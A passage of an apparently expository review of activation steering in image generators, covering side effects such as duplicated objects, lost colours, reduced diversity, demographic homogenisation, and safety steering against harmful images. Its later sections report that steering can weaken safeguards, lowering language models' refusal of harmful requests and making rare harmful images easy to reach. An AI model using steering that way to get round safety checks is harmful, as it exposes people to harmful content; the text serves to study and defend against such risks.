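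8. Report the share of complete images, the share of requested objects that appear, and the share of images with exactly the right numbers, each with an interval. Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval should come from resampling whole prompts instead of single images.

Wang and Lin already follow part of this protocol. They generated 100 images for each of five random seeds and reported the standard deviation between seeds. For six objects, it was 2.7 points with Attend-and-Excite and 3.3 with plain SDXL.

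## Unwanted changes in the steered output

A steered image can contain every requested object and still be worse than the unsteered version. Steering that restores a missing bowl may also add a second bowl, change the bowl's colour or make the whole image look less natural. Several of these faults increase with the steering strength α, so an operator has to decide how many to accept in exchange for fewer omissions.

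### Extra objects

Baek and colleagues list over-generation as the only side effect among OSI's limitations. They show examples but don't report how often it occurs. GenEval's two-object score doesn't penalise extra objects, so an operator has to count them to find the rate.

The count needs an unsteered baseline because image generators often draw the wrong number of objects even without steering. If 12% of images have too many objects without steering and 20% have too many with it, from the same starting noise, steering accounts for only 8 of the 20 percentage points. An automatic counter can do much of the counting. Wadhwa and colleagues had people check 14,400 images, and the results supported automated scoring for requests of up to 50 objects.

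Both explanations of why OSI works would also account for the extra objects. If the direction means "not drawn yet", OSI keeps a word in that state after its object has appeared. In the car and book example, both objects were recognisable by the fifth step, but OSI normally continues until the fifteenth. If the direction just attracts attention, it does so from any image patch whose query fits, and nothing limits the object to one place.

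Baek and colleagues suggest lowering the strength. Stopping after five steps might also help and would keep more than half of the gain on two-object prompts, but they don't report how either change affects the number of extra objects. An operator with a detector could instead shift only the words whose objects are missing, which would avoid pushing the other objects towards duplicates.

Some words in a prompt name things that don't belong in the picture, as in "a bowl that used to hold strawberries". *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) reports that all eight image generators in its tests drew things a prompt mentioned but didn't call for, and that conventional metrics reward this. OSI could make the problem worse. The instructions for the language model that picks the words to shift specify visible, physical objects but don't cover objects the prompt only mentions. If the model picks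 "strawberries", OSI strengthens a word the generator may already follow too readily.

### Lost colours

Strengthening an object's word can weaken the words that describe the object. This may be why the colour score on FLUX.1-dev fell from 0.792 without steering to 0.768 when Baek and colleagues shifted only the object words. The score was 0.789 when they shifted only the attribute words, and it rose above the unsteered score only when they shifted both.

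Suppose a patch gives "blue" and "bowl" equal scores, so each gets half of their combined attention. If steering raises the score of "bowl" by 1.5, the share of "blue" drops to 18%. The patch then receives much less information about the bowl's colour than about the bowl itself, and the model may draw a white one. Raising both scores by 1.5 restores the even split. The loss isn't inevitable, though. The texture score rose from 0.642 to 0.674 even when only the object words were shifted.

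A vector for an unprompted concept can also damage the attributes of other objects. CASteer adds the same vector to every patch, so steering towards a silver spoon might turn the bowl silver. Comparing pairs of images generated from the same noise makes such changes easy to see, whereas an average colour score doesn't show which object changed.

### Image quality

Baek and colleagues measured quality with MUSIQ and MANIQA, two neural networks that predict how people would rate a picture. Neither needs a perfect reference image. MUSIQ processes the picture at several sizes to capture both fine detail and overall composition, while MANIQA uses several kinds of attention to relate different parts of the picture. Higher scores are better. Neither network receives the prompt, so a sharp picture can score well even if it contains objects the prompt didn't ask for.

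| Model and prompts | MUSIQ, unsteered | MUSIQ, OSI | MANIQA, unsteered | MANIQA, OSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.7492 | 0.7535 | 0.5435 | 0.5652 |
| FLUX.1-dev, T2I-CompBench | 0.7204 | 0.7190 | 0.4832 | 0.4823 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.7558 | 0.7538 | 0.5167 | 0.5117 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, T2I-CompBench | 0.7280 | 0.7264 | 0.4829 | 0.4778 |

Six of the eight scores fell, each by about 0.005 or less. The largest change was an increase of 0.022 on FLUX.1-dev. At these settings, OSI has little effect on average quality.

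A few ruined images can leave the average score almost unchanged. If 2% of the images dropped from 0.54 to 0.20 on MANIQA and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.007. An operator should look at the lowest-scoring images as well as the mean.

Steering strength seems to affect image quality more than duration does. On two-object prompts, steering FLUX.1-dev for 15 steps raised MANIQA, an image quality score, from 0.473 to 0.480, and steering for all 30 steps also gave 0.480. When Baek and colleagues varied the strength, α, moderate values kept the score steady or raised it slightly, but excessive values perceptibly reduced quality.

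### Less variety and colour

Steering can make the images for a prompt more alike, which quality scores for single images cannot detect. Meral and colleagues measured this for the steering vectors that reproduce a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, the model of human preferences. They calculated diversity as the average cosine distance between embeddings of images made from the same prompt but different noise, using the vision model DINOv3. The steering vectors reduced diversity to 52.2% of the original model's value.

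Colour energy fell to 0.542 of its original value. It is the summed variance of an image's two colour channels, with brightness separated into a third channel. If both colour channels shrank equally, the standard deviation of the colours fell by about 26%.

The vectors inherited these losses from the tuned model, whose ratios were 0.517 for diversity and 0.550 for colour energy. Another model, trained on the same reward but without the penalty for departing from the original, kept only 0.456 of the diversity and 0.379 of the colour energy. Its vectors matched both figures to within 0.002.

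These figures come from a different method and reward than those used for omission repair, so they don't show that OSI reduces variety or colour. Baek and colleagues report neither measure. An operator still has reason to check, because a loss of diversity also makes retrying with new noise less useful.

Less colour isn't necessarily a fault in a single picture. In one study, 25 raters preferred the steered images to the original model's in 64% of comparisons. But the colour change explains little of the higher preference score, because Meral and colleagues got only 8% of the gain when they recoloured the original model's images to match the tuned model's palette. Much of the colour loss may therefore be avoidable, and the results without the penalty suggest that a stronger penalty during training could reduce it.

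### Why a straight push can go too far

During training, the later layers of a network learn to process the activations that the earlier layers normally produce, which fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors. Adding a direction moves an activation along a straight line. If the normal activations lie on a curved surface, that line soon leaves the surface.

Suppose normal activations are pairs of numbers on a circle of radius 1. The unsteered activation is (1, 0), the target is (0, 1), and the direction between them is (−1, 1). Adding this direction with strength α = 1 gives exactly the target. With α = 0.5 the result is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre, and with α = 1.5 it is (−0.5, 1.5), which is 1.58 from the centre. The later layers were not trained on activations like these last two, so they may produce artefacts.

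Pushing activations outside their normal range isn't always harmful. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a steering vector in a language model almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly, even if the vector comes from real pairs of prompts. Steered models often still work well, so how far the activations are from normal matters more than whether a prompt could produce them exactly.

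The direction of the steering vector also matters. When Meral and colleagues replaced their fitted vectors with random ones of the same lengths, PickScore fell by 4.7 points instead of rising by 1.4. Random vectors of moderate length did little in the older face generator of Haas and colleagues. The difference may be because Meral and colleagues add vectors at nearly every layer.

CASteer's rescaling partly fixes the problem. It would turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.71, 0.71), which is back on the circle, but it works perfectly in this example only because all normal activations have the same length. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) instead makes the push proportional to the length of the current activation, so that one value of α doesn't overwhelm layers with small activations.

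A more ambitious repair uses a model of what normal activations look like. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from a language model. They mixed each steered activation with noise in equal parts, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps, which moved the activation back towards the normal range. In one example, ordinary steering towards scientific testing methods made the language model repeat the same few words, while corrected steering produced a readable sentence on the topic. The correction made the text more fluent for a given strength of the concept. Luo and colleagues tested it only on language models, and an image generator would need its own activation model.

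### Curved paths for graded changes

Some concepts come in degrees. Hair, for example, can be straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) examined whether the activations for such a series lie on a straight line in FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. They generated images of all five levels from the same noise and recorded what one layer added to the image patches.

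For each level in between, Butt and colleagues measured how much of the displacement from the first level lay off the line between the two ends. A value of 0 means the level lies on the line, and 1 means the displacement is at right angles to it. All the intermediate levels scored above 0.4, most of them above 0.7. They conclude that at most 30% of a typical displacement lies along the line. But if the measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name "residual norm" suggests, a value of 0.7 leaves √(1 − 0.49), or 71%, of the length along the line. The paths would still be curved, but less sharply than the 30% figure implies.

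Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve γ through the activations of all five levels. A small network e estimates the position of the current activation x on the curve, and steering then moves it along the curve:

x' = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If γ is a straight line, this reduces to ordinary steering. On the circle, moving 45 degrees from (1, 0) stays within the normal range and ends at (0.71, 0.71). The name comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build functions from learned one-dimensional curves.

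Butt and colleagues judged the images partly by FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images. A network trained to recognise objects turns every image into a vector of features. If the features have averages μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂ in the two sets, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2}).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is 0 when the two sets have the same averages and covariances. Here the reference set was images the model generated when prompted directly for each level. On FLUX.1-schnell with one sampling step, FID was 47.9 with straight steering and 28.6 with KANSteer. On FLUX.1-dev, FID was 46.7 with straight steering and 33.8 with KANSteer, even though the curve came from FLUX.1-schnell.

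The difference in FID reflects more than image quality. Butt and colleagues pooled all five levels of curliness before calculating FID, and straight steering tended to leave hair straight and then make it suddenly curly, which produced too few images of wavy hair. That shortage worsens FID even if every picture looks natural. However, straight steering also produced visible artefacts when the researchers fitted both methods to the first three levels and extrapolated to the last two.

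KANSteer also changed less of the rest of the picture than straight steering did. On FLUX.1-dev, the LPIPS distance between steered and unsteered images, a measure of how different they look, was 0.177 for KANSteer and 0.212 for straight steering. KANSteer needs more data, though. Fitting it used 800 noise samples at each of five levels, or 4,000 images per concept.

A curved path is most useful for a gradual change such as "slightly wavier hair". Adding a missing bowl has no obvious intermediate states to fit a curve to, and Butt and colleagues didn't test omissions.

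### Steering only where it is needed

Changing fewer layers can also protect the rest of the output. The clearest evidence comes from a study of music generators, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026). To find the layers that control a concept such as the singer's gender, the researchers ran a model on a prompt for a male voice but gave one cross-attention layer the keys and values from a prompt for a female voice. If the voice changed, that layer helped control it. In ACE-Step, two of the 24 cross-attention layers had most of the control over voices, tempo, mood, instruments and genres.

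They then steered either all 24 layers or only those two. At the same α, steering all 24 changes the music more, so to compare the two fairly they tried many strengths and plotted how well each track matched the target concept against how much of the original track it preserved. For vectors made from averaged differences, the area under this curve was 0.075 with all layers and 0.104 with two, which means that steering only two layers achieved more of the requested change at the same level of preservation.

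Listeners also favored the two-layer version. Staniszewski and colleagues collected 1,279 ratings from 32 people, who were asked in part which version better added the concept without spoiling the original. The two-layer version won 47% of these comparisons and the all-layer version won 15%, with the rest tied. An automatic audio-quality score, averaged over the strengths tested, barely differed between the two versions (6.792 and 6.787). But as strength increased, quality declined steadily with all-layer steering and held up better when only the chosen layers were steered.

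Steering every layer except the important ones often failed to add the concept at all, so steering those layers mostly caused side effects. Steering only the important layers also helped when the researchers added piano and violin together, raising the area from 0.048 to 0.094. But choosing layers made a method based on weight changes worse.

OSI's results on FLUX.1-dev were similar. Steering all heads did worse on lists of four or more objects than steering the 300 best. But finding the right layers may take more work in image generators. Staniszewski and colleagues note that in earlier studies, largely separate layers handled different kinds of visual concept. Even in ACE-Step, where the same two layers handled every concept, the search took about 33 hours on a graphics processor.

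Unwanted changes also depend on where in the network the steering is applied. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports an FID below 2 for steering the text encoder and between 6 and 13 for steering inside the image generator. A low FID can also mean that the steering had little effect, so a fair comparison requires steering that is equally effective in both places.

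An operator can also avoid steering images that don't need it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a test where only some pictures, such as those with bananas, were supposed to become blurry. Ordinary steering blurred all pictures equally as strength rose. A version that adjusted the strength to the activations affected mainly the banana pictures. It usually blurred more than the banana in those pictures, so choosing which images to change was easier than choosing which part of each one to change.

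### Related concepts that move together

Similar concepts have similar activations, so steering towards one may affect another. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured this overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (*You Can't Have It Both Ways*, 2026). They recorded activations for a concept such as "horse" and for its neighbours, such as "donkey" and "mare". For "horse", the overlap κ is the share of horse activations that lie as close to some neighbour's activation as horse activations typically lie to one another. κ was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

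The researchers studied the removal of concepts, where overlap sets a limit on precision. Let ε be the highest chance that the removed concept still appears for any prompt, and let γ be the average change in activations for prompts about other concepts. Under their assumptions,

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L describes how strongly a change in activations can affect the chance of drawing a concept. If κ is above zero, removing horses completely must also change the activations for something else.

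Removing castles with STEREO, one of the strongest removal methods, cut the success rate for neighbouring concepts to 32% of its original level, and removing dogs cut it to 2%. On FLUX, a different method cut the rate for neighbours to between 36% and 41%, while unrelated concepts kept at least 95%, so the damage was specific to similar concepts.

The formula doesn't apply to adding a missing object, because complete removal must change every activation that could produce a horse, whereas a repair only has to change the activations for one picture. But the overlap is a property of the generator, so it could still cause unwanted changes during a repair. If a prompt asks for a horse and a donkey, a vector for "horse" might turn the donkey into a second horse. A vector from paired prompts could favour horses in this way. OSI's direction is less likely to, because it is the same for all objects.

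Contrasting the concept with a similar one may help. An operator could subtract activations for "a donkey in a field" from those for "a horse in a field", which leaves mainly the difference between the two animals. The resulting vector might work well for keeping a horse from becoming a donkey but poorly for creating a horse where there is no animal, because it lacks the features that horses and donkeys share. Tests should therefore include prompts for similar concepts, both with and without the steered concept.

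Steering closer to the text might also separate similar concepts better. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found no measurable overlap in the output of FLUX's T5 text encoder for the five concepts they checked, but in SDXL's CLIP text encoding, nine of ten concepts overlapped with others.

### Choosing the strength

Values of α from different methods aren't comparable, so it helps to express the push in a meaningful unit. OSI measures it in standard deviations of the keys, and Luo and colleagues measure it as a multiple of the average activation's length. The operator then generates images for the same prompts from the same noise at several strengths, including zero, and records the recovered objects and the side effects.

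The table gives an invented example with 400 prompts. The second column is the share of images that contain every requested object, and the third is the share that contain every object but too many copies of one. The last column is the average LPIPS distance from the unsteered image, measured only on prompts whose unsteered image was already complete. Those images needed no repair, so any change to them is unrequested.

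| α | Complete | Complete, with extras | MANIQA | Unrequested change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 4% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 2 | 54% | 6% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 62% | 9% | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 65% | 16% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 64% | 23% | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Plotting the share of complete images against one of the side effects, with a point for each strength, makes it easier to choose a strength. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Raising α from 2 to 4 adds 8 points of complete images and 3 points of extras. Raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 3 points of complete images but 7 points of extras, and quality starts to fall.

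The best choice of α depends on what the images are for. Let c be the harm from an image with extras relative to the benefit of one more complete image. Raising α is worthwhile as long as the increase in complete images is larger than c times the increase in extras. If c is 1, the operator should stop at α = 4, where 53% of the images are complete without extras. Raising α to 6 is worthwhile only if c is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and the lower quality is acceptable. With 400 images, the 3-point gain in complete images could be due to chance, which favours the lower strength.

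The unrequested change also needs a baseline. Staniszewski and colleagues limited their steering strengths so that steering never changed a track more than a change of prompt would. An operator could set a similar limit for images by rewording the prompt, keeping the noise fixed, and measuring the LPIPS distance between the two pictures. If rewording changes the picture by 0.25 on average, α = 6 in the example is too strong, because steering then preserves the picture no better than rewording does.

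Some ranges of α may need more closely spaced values. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) reports a smooth trade-off between style and content when steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards artistic styles, so a few widely spaced values may be enough for a style. Butt and colleagues, however, saw sudden jumps with straight steering on FLUX.1. After a rough sweep, the operator should add values wherever the results change quickly, then check the chosen value on new prompts.

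Using one strength for all images is still a compromise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering may be unreliable because different inputs need pushes of very different sizes. When time allows, an operator can generate the image without steering, check it, and steer only if something is missing. They can start with a low α and raise it if the object still doesn't appear. With simple two-object prompts, about four in five images from FLUX.1-dev would need no steering.

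## Wider effects on behaviour and safety

Counting bowls and comparing colours reveal only the side effects an operator thinks to look for. Steering can also change things that seem unrelated to its target, such as who appears in a picture or how often a model produces harmful content. The broadest measurements of these effects come from language models, where researchers can score one response for dozens of properties.

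### Side effects across 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open language models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 67 behaviours they studied include empathy, use of analogies, very short answers and refusal of risky requests. They computed each steering direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair encouraged the behaviour and the other suppressed it.

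They applied each direction at five strengths to 96 prompts, which ranged from vague requests to angry customer messages. They generated four responses per prompt at each strength, about 128,000 per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4, which produced about 8.6 million scores per model.

To measure how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j, the researchers fitted a line to j's scores as the strength increased and averaged the slopes over all prompts. They multiplied this average, M_ij, by w_i, the width of the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent:

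Δ_ij = w_i·M_ij.

If a score rises by 10 points per unit of strength and the range is 0.04 wide, the side effect is 0.4 points.

Some directions did not work, but steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. On average, steering one of these behaviours also significantly changed 33% of all other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B and about half in the other two models, which amounts to 22 to 33 behaviours. The median size of these side effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

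Some of these side effects are related. A single pattern, in which responses become either more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the effects. A model that elaborates more also gives more examples and volunteers more suggestions. Still, about half of the significant effects came mostly from something else.

### Why low similarity doesn't mean safe

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between a new steering direction and the refusal direction isn't a reliable check of whether steering will affect refusal. This check is a common precaution, and a cosine near zero is taken to mean that the new direction won't affect refusal. In all three models, however, directions more similar to the refusal direction did not raise refusal more. The correlations were slightly negative, between −0.22 and −0.11, and the data rule out anything stronger than a weak positive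 correlation.

Steering towards one concept can affect another even when the cosine between their directions is 0. One reason is that the cosine compares the directions at the layer where steering adds them, while behaviour also depends on what later layers do with the change. As an invented example, suppose that activations have two numbers, and that friendliness has the direction (1, 0) and refusal has (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Suppose also that later layers turn an added (1, 0) into (1, −0.5), and that in their output a higher first number makes the response friendlier and a higher second number makes refusal more likely. Steering towards friendliness then also lowers the second number by 0.5, which makes refusal less likely.

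In the same example, steering towards refusal raises friendliness by 0.5, so the two side effects have opposite signs. In real models, 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other also had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it must mispredict one of these two effects. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit.

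### Forecasting the effects

Ong and colleagues' forecast makes the calculation from the example with numbers estimated from the model. They recorded activations from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model. From these they fitted a matrix W, which predicts how an activation changes over the next four or five layers, and a probe r_j for each behaviour. The forecast for steering along v_i is

M̂_ij = (Wv_i)·r_j.

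Computing the forecast requires no steering. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction (increase or decrease) right in 68–78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecast got 68%, 78% and 71% of the signs right in the three models, only slightly more than plain cosine similarity, which got 66%, 75% and 67%. These differences could be due to chance. However, the forecast ranks the affected behaviours better overall and also covers behaviours for which no steering direction works.

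However, the forecast misses most of the largest effects, as the flagged tenth contained only 18–23% of them. Listing the behaviours that steering usually changes most was a better way to find large effects, but it requires earlier steering experiments. The forecast can help an operator decide what to test first, but it can't show that a direction is safe to use.

The scores also depend on an AI judge. A second judge largely agreed with it, but when one of the researchers rated examples for 15 important behaviours, agreement with the AI judge met the team's standard for only four.

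*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) tries to reduce the side effects of steering language models. Its method finds the least disruptive change that produces a required amount of steering in a given direction. It uses ordinary activations to estimate which changes are disruptive, since a push of the same size may do little harm in one direction and a lot in another.

The percentages may not carry over to image generators. Initiative and refusal have no direct counterpart in a picture, and the split between elaborate and terse answers may be specific to text. Ong and colleagues shifted the activation of every token in one layer, whereas OSI shifts only the keys of selected words, and only for half of the sampling steps. In an image generator, each step changes the input to the next, so a map across a few layers may predict the outcome poorly. The objection to cosine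 similarity applies to image generators too, because later layers can change the effect of a direction in any network.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on images by steering towards 67 concepts and checking every image for all of them. With the same number of prompts, strengths and repeats, this would take about 129,000 images. Cui and colleagues measured 14.7 seconds per image, so the full set would take about 22 days on one graphics processor.

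### Effects on the people in a picture

Steering an image generator can have unintended effects on how it depicts people. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) show a direction for age that also changes gender. The prompts used to compute it paired young women with old men. Ekin and Gandelsman reduced the problem by using balanced prompts, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and by averaging only the activations of the words for age.

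Steering meant to make pictures fairer can also have side effects. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) tested prompts for groups of two to four people in 30 occupations. They measured racial imbalance across all images on a scale from 0 (equal shares of four categories) to 1 (a single category). Adding one demographic vector to the text encoding of each prompt cut the imbalance on FLUX.1-dev from 0.748 to 0.079.

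But within each picture, the people became more alike. The researchers measured this with

H = −Σ p_g log p_g / log min(n, 8),

where n is the number of faces and p_g is the share of them in group g, one of eight combinations of race and gender. For a picture of two people, H is 1 if they belong to different groups and 0 if they belong to the same one. The average fell from 0.524 to 0.285. A service could therefore report balanced totals while each picture showed a uniform group.

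To avoid this, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön locate each person during sampling and steer them separately. This raised H to 0.794, with an imbalance of 0.299. For four people, it took 2.2 times as long as ordinary sampling. The method also ignores what the user specified, so a request for four male doctors may produce women. An automatic classifier assigned the groups, so the results don't cover people who don't fit its four racial categories and two genders.

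### Steering away from harmful images

An operator can also use steering to suppress harmful content. The difficulty is leaving harmless prompts alone.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) address this with Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT). They wrote 2,300 pairs of similar prompts with the help of a language model. In one pair, a tourist poses in a replica pillory at a fair, while in the other prompt a crowd throws stones at a bleeding prisoner. CAT averages the activations z over all tokens to get z̄, then changes every token by the same amount:

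z' = z + α·C(z̄)·(T(z̄) − z̄).

T is a small neural network that moves unsafe activations towards safe ones. C is a gate that is 1 if z̄ resembles the unsafe examples and 0 otherwise. When C is 0, the activations don't change. A simple version of the gate is 1 if each number in z̄ lies within the range typical of unsafe examples. Another version uses a distance that accounts for how the unsafe activations vary together, which gives a tighter boundary.

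The training of T provides a second form of conditioning. For an unsafe activation z_u and its safe partner z_s, the loss is

L = ‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖.

The first term trains T to turn unsafe activations into safe ones. The second penalises changes to activations that are already safe, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The researchers tested CAT on two image generators, Z-Image and Infinity. They used an automatic safety judge to check images from unsafe prompts, and a CLIP score to measure how well images from harmless prompts matched the text. The table compares CAT (trained with λ = 0.5) to adding the average difference between safe and unsafe activations. The strength varies between rows.

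| Model and method | Gate | Unsafe images | CLIP score, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image, unsteered | – | 33.91% | 0.35 |
| Z-Image, average difference | Range | 9.57% | 0.34 |
| Z-Image, CAT | None | 6.96% | 0.33 |
| Infinity, unsteered | – | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Infinity, average difference | None | 12.17% | 0.32 |
| Infinity, CAT | None | 2.17% | 0.18 |
| Infinity, CAT | Range | 4.78% | 0.32 |

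On Infinity, CAT without the gate suppressed more unsafe images but badly damaged harmless ones. On Z-Image, the best setting needed no gate, because the second term of the loss gave enough protection. A gate can also fail to open. With the tighter boundary on Z-Image, 34.78% of the images were still unsafe, about as many as without steering.

CAT's lead over the simpler vector on Z-Image is small, with 16 unsafe images against 22 on 230 test prompts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report the best of several settings for each method, so results on new prompts may be worse. They recommend steering both the text encoder and the image network, which was clearly better on Infinity. On Z-Image, however, steering the text encoder alone left just 2.17% of images unsafe, with a CLIP score of 0.32.

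Averaging over all tokens is another weakness, because it can hide a small detail. One of the unsafe prompts describes a spiderweb tattoo with a swastika in its centre. If the symbol covers 1% of the picture, it may barely move the average.

Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, steer the predicted velocity instead of activations. At each step, the network computes one velocity for the user's prompt, one for a safe replacement and one for the content to avoid. The sampler then follows

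v* = v_prompt + α(v_safe − v_prompt) − β(v_avoid − v_prompt).

Because the network recomputes all three velocities at every step, the correction adapts to the developing picture. With the correction, the share of FLUX.1 images in which a detector found nudity fell from 70.7% to 37.3% on one set of unsafe prompts, and from 55.7% to 24.4% on another set written to get around safeguards. Images for harmless prompts changed, but matched their text as well as before. A provider would still need to filter the output because many unsafe images remained.

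Removing a concept from the weights also has side effects. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods on Stable Diffusion. Accuracy on concepts the methods were supposed to preserve fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%. Attributes also moved to other objects. After a method erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Erasing a general concept such as "vehicle" often left the model able to generate cars.

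### Does steering add any new risk?

Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards or bring back content that its provider meant to remove. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that language models refused fewer harmful requests even when they were steered for harmless purposes.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that better image generation could help people create misleading content. They argue that OSI steers what the model already represents and adds no new knowledge, so the benefits outweigh the risks "provided that standard safety protocols for generative models are maintained".

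The premise holds for OSI because it uses the same few directions for every object, so those directions can't contain a picture of any particular one. It is weaker for vectors that researchers fit to a tuned model or to example images. For instance, the fixed vectors of Meral and colleagues restored much of the likeness of people the original model had never seen.

Steering can make a model more dangerous even if it teaches the model nothing new, because a hidden capability does little harm as long as nobody can reach it. Suppose a model produces some kind of harmful picture once in 1,000 attempts, and steering raises this to once in two. A person who wants the picture now needs two attempts on average instead of 1,000.

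How much risk steering adds depends on what the user could do without it. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model, so a steering method mainly saves them data, time and money. For a user of a hosted service, who can normally change only the prompt, a new steering control could make a much bigger difference. The "no new knowledge" argument doesn't account for this difference in access. This makes the condition that Baek and colleagues attach to the argument very important, but they don't specify which protocols they mean or test whether those protocols still work when OSI is on.

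### Who can steer, and what a provider should check

Steering requires access to the running network, which only some versions of FLUX.2 provide. According to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models to challenge Nano Banana*, the Pro and Flex versions are hosted services, while users can download the weights of the Dev version. To download them from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page, users must share their contact details and accept a licence and an acceptable use policy. These terms can forbid misuse but can't technically prevent it once a user has the weights.

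The developer therefore has to do much of its safety work before release. Black Forest Labs reports in its model card, *FLUX.2 dev*, that it filtered the training data and evaluated the models for risks including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It also describes third-party evaluations of these risks in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Filtering is especially relevant to steering because it limits what the model can learn. But it is no guarantee, since models can combine concepts they learned separately.

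On a hosted service, users can steer only if the provider offers a control, such as a slider for age or style. The provider decides which directions are available and how strongly users can apply them. Ekin and Gandelsman describe an automatic search for a suitable range of strengths, which generates images at several strengths and discards those that differ too little or too much from the unsteered image. A provider could use this search to set a slider's limits. But the search measures only visual change, so the provider must test separately whether the images are harmful.

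That test can use the same paired comparisons as a test for missing objects, but at the highest strength users can select. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* treats changes in prompts, activations and outputs as separate challenges for a safeguard, so the test prompts should include new wordings. Prompts for groups of people would show whether a control makes people more alike or overrides what the user asked for.

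Controls can also interact, so testing each one alone isn't enough. Twenty sliders form 190 pairs, and a provider that can't test every pair could limit how many sliders a user may combine. A filter that examines the finished picture should always stay on, because it doesn't depend on how the picture was made.

To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of images are harmful, a provider must test about 3,000 images and find no harmful ones. Even then, a service that makes a million images a day could produce up to 1,000 harmful ones daily, and people who look for weaknesses may find prompts that the test didn't cover.

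Users should know when a service steers their images and towards what. This matters most when the prompt didn't ask for the concept. If an operator adds a particular brand of silver spoon to every picture of food, the result is an advertisement that the user may not notice. The provider should also disclose the known side effects, the strengths it tested and the failure rates with and without steering. It can do this without publishing the vectors.
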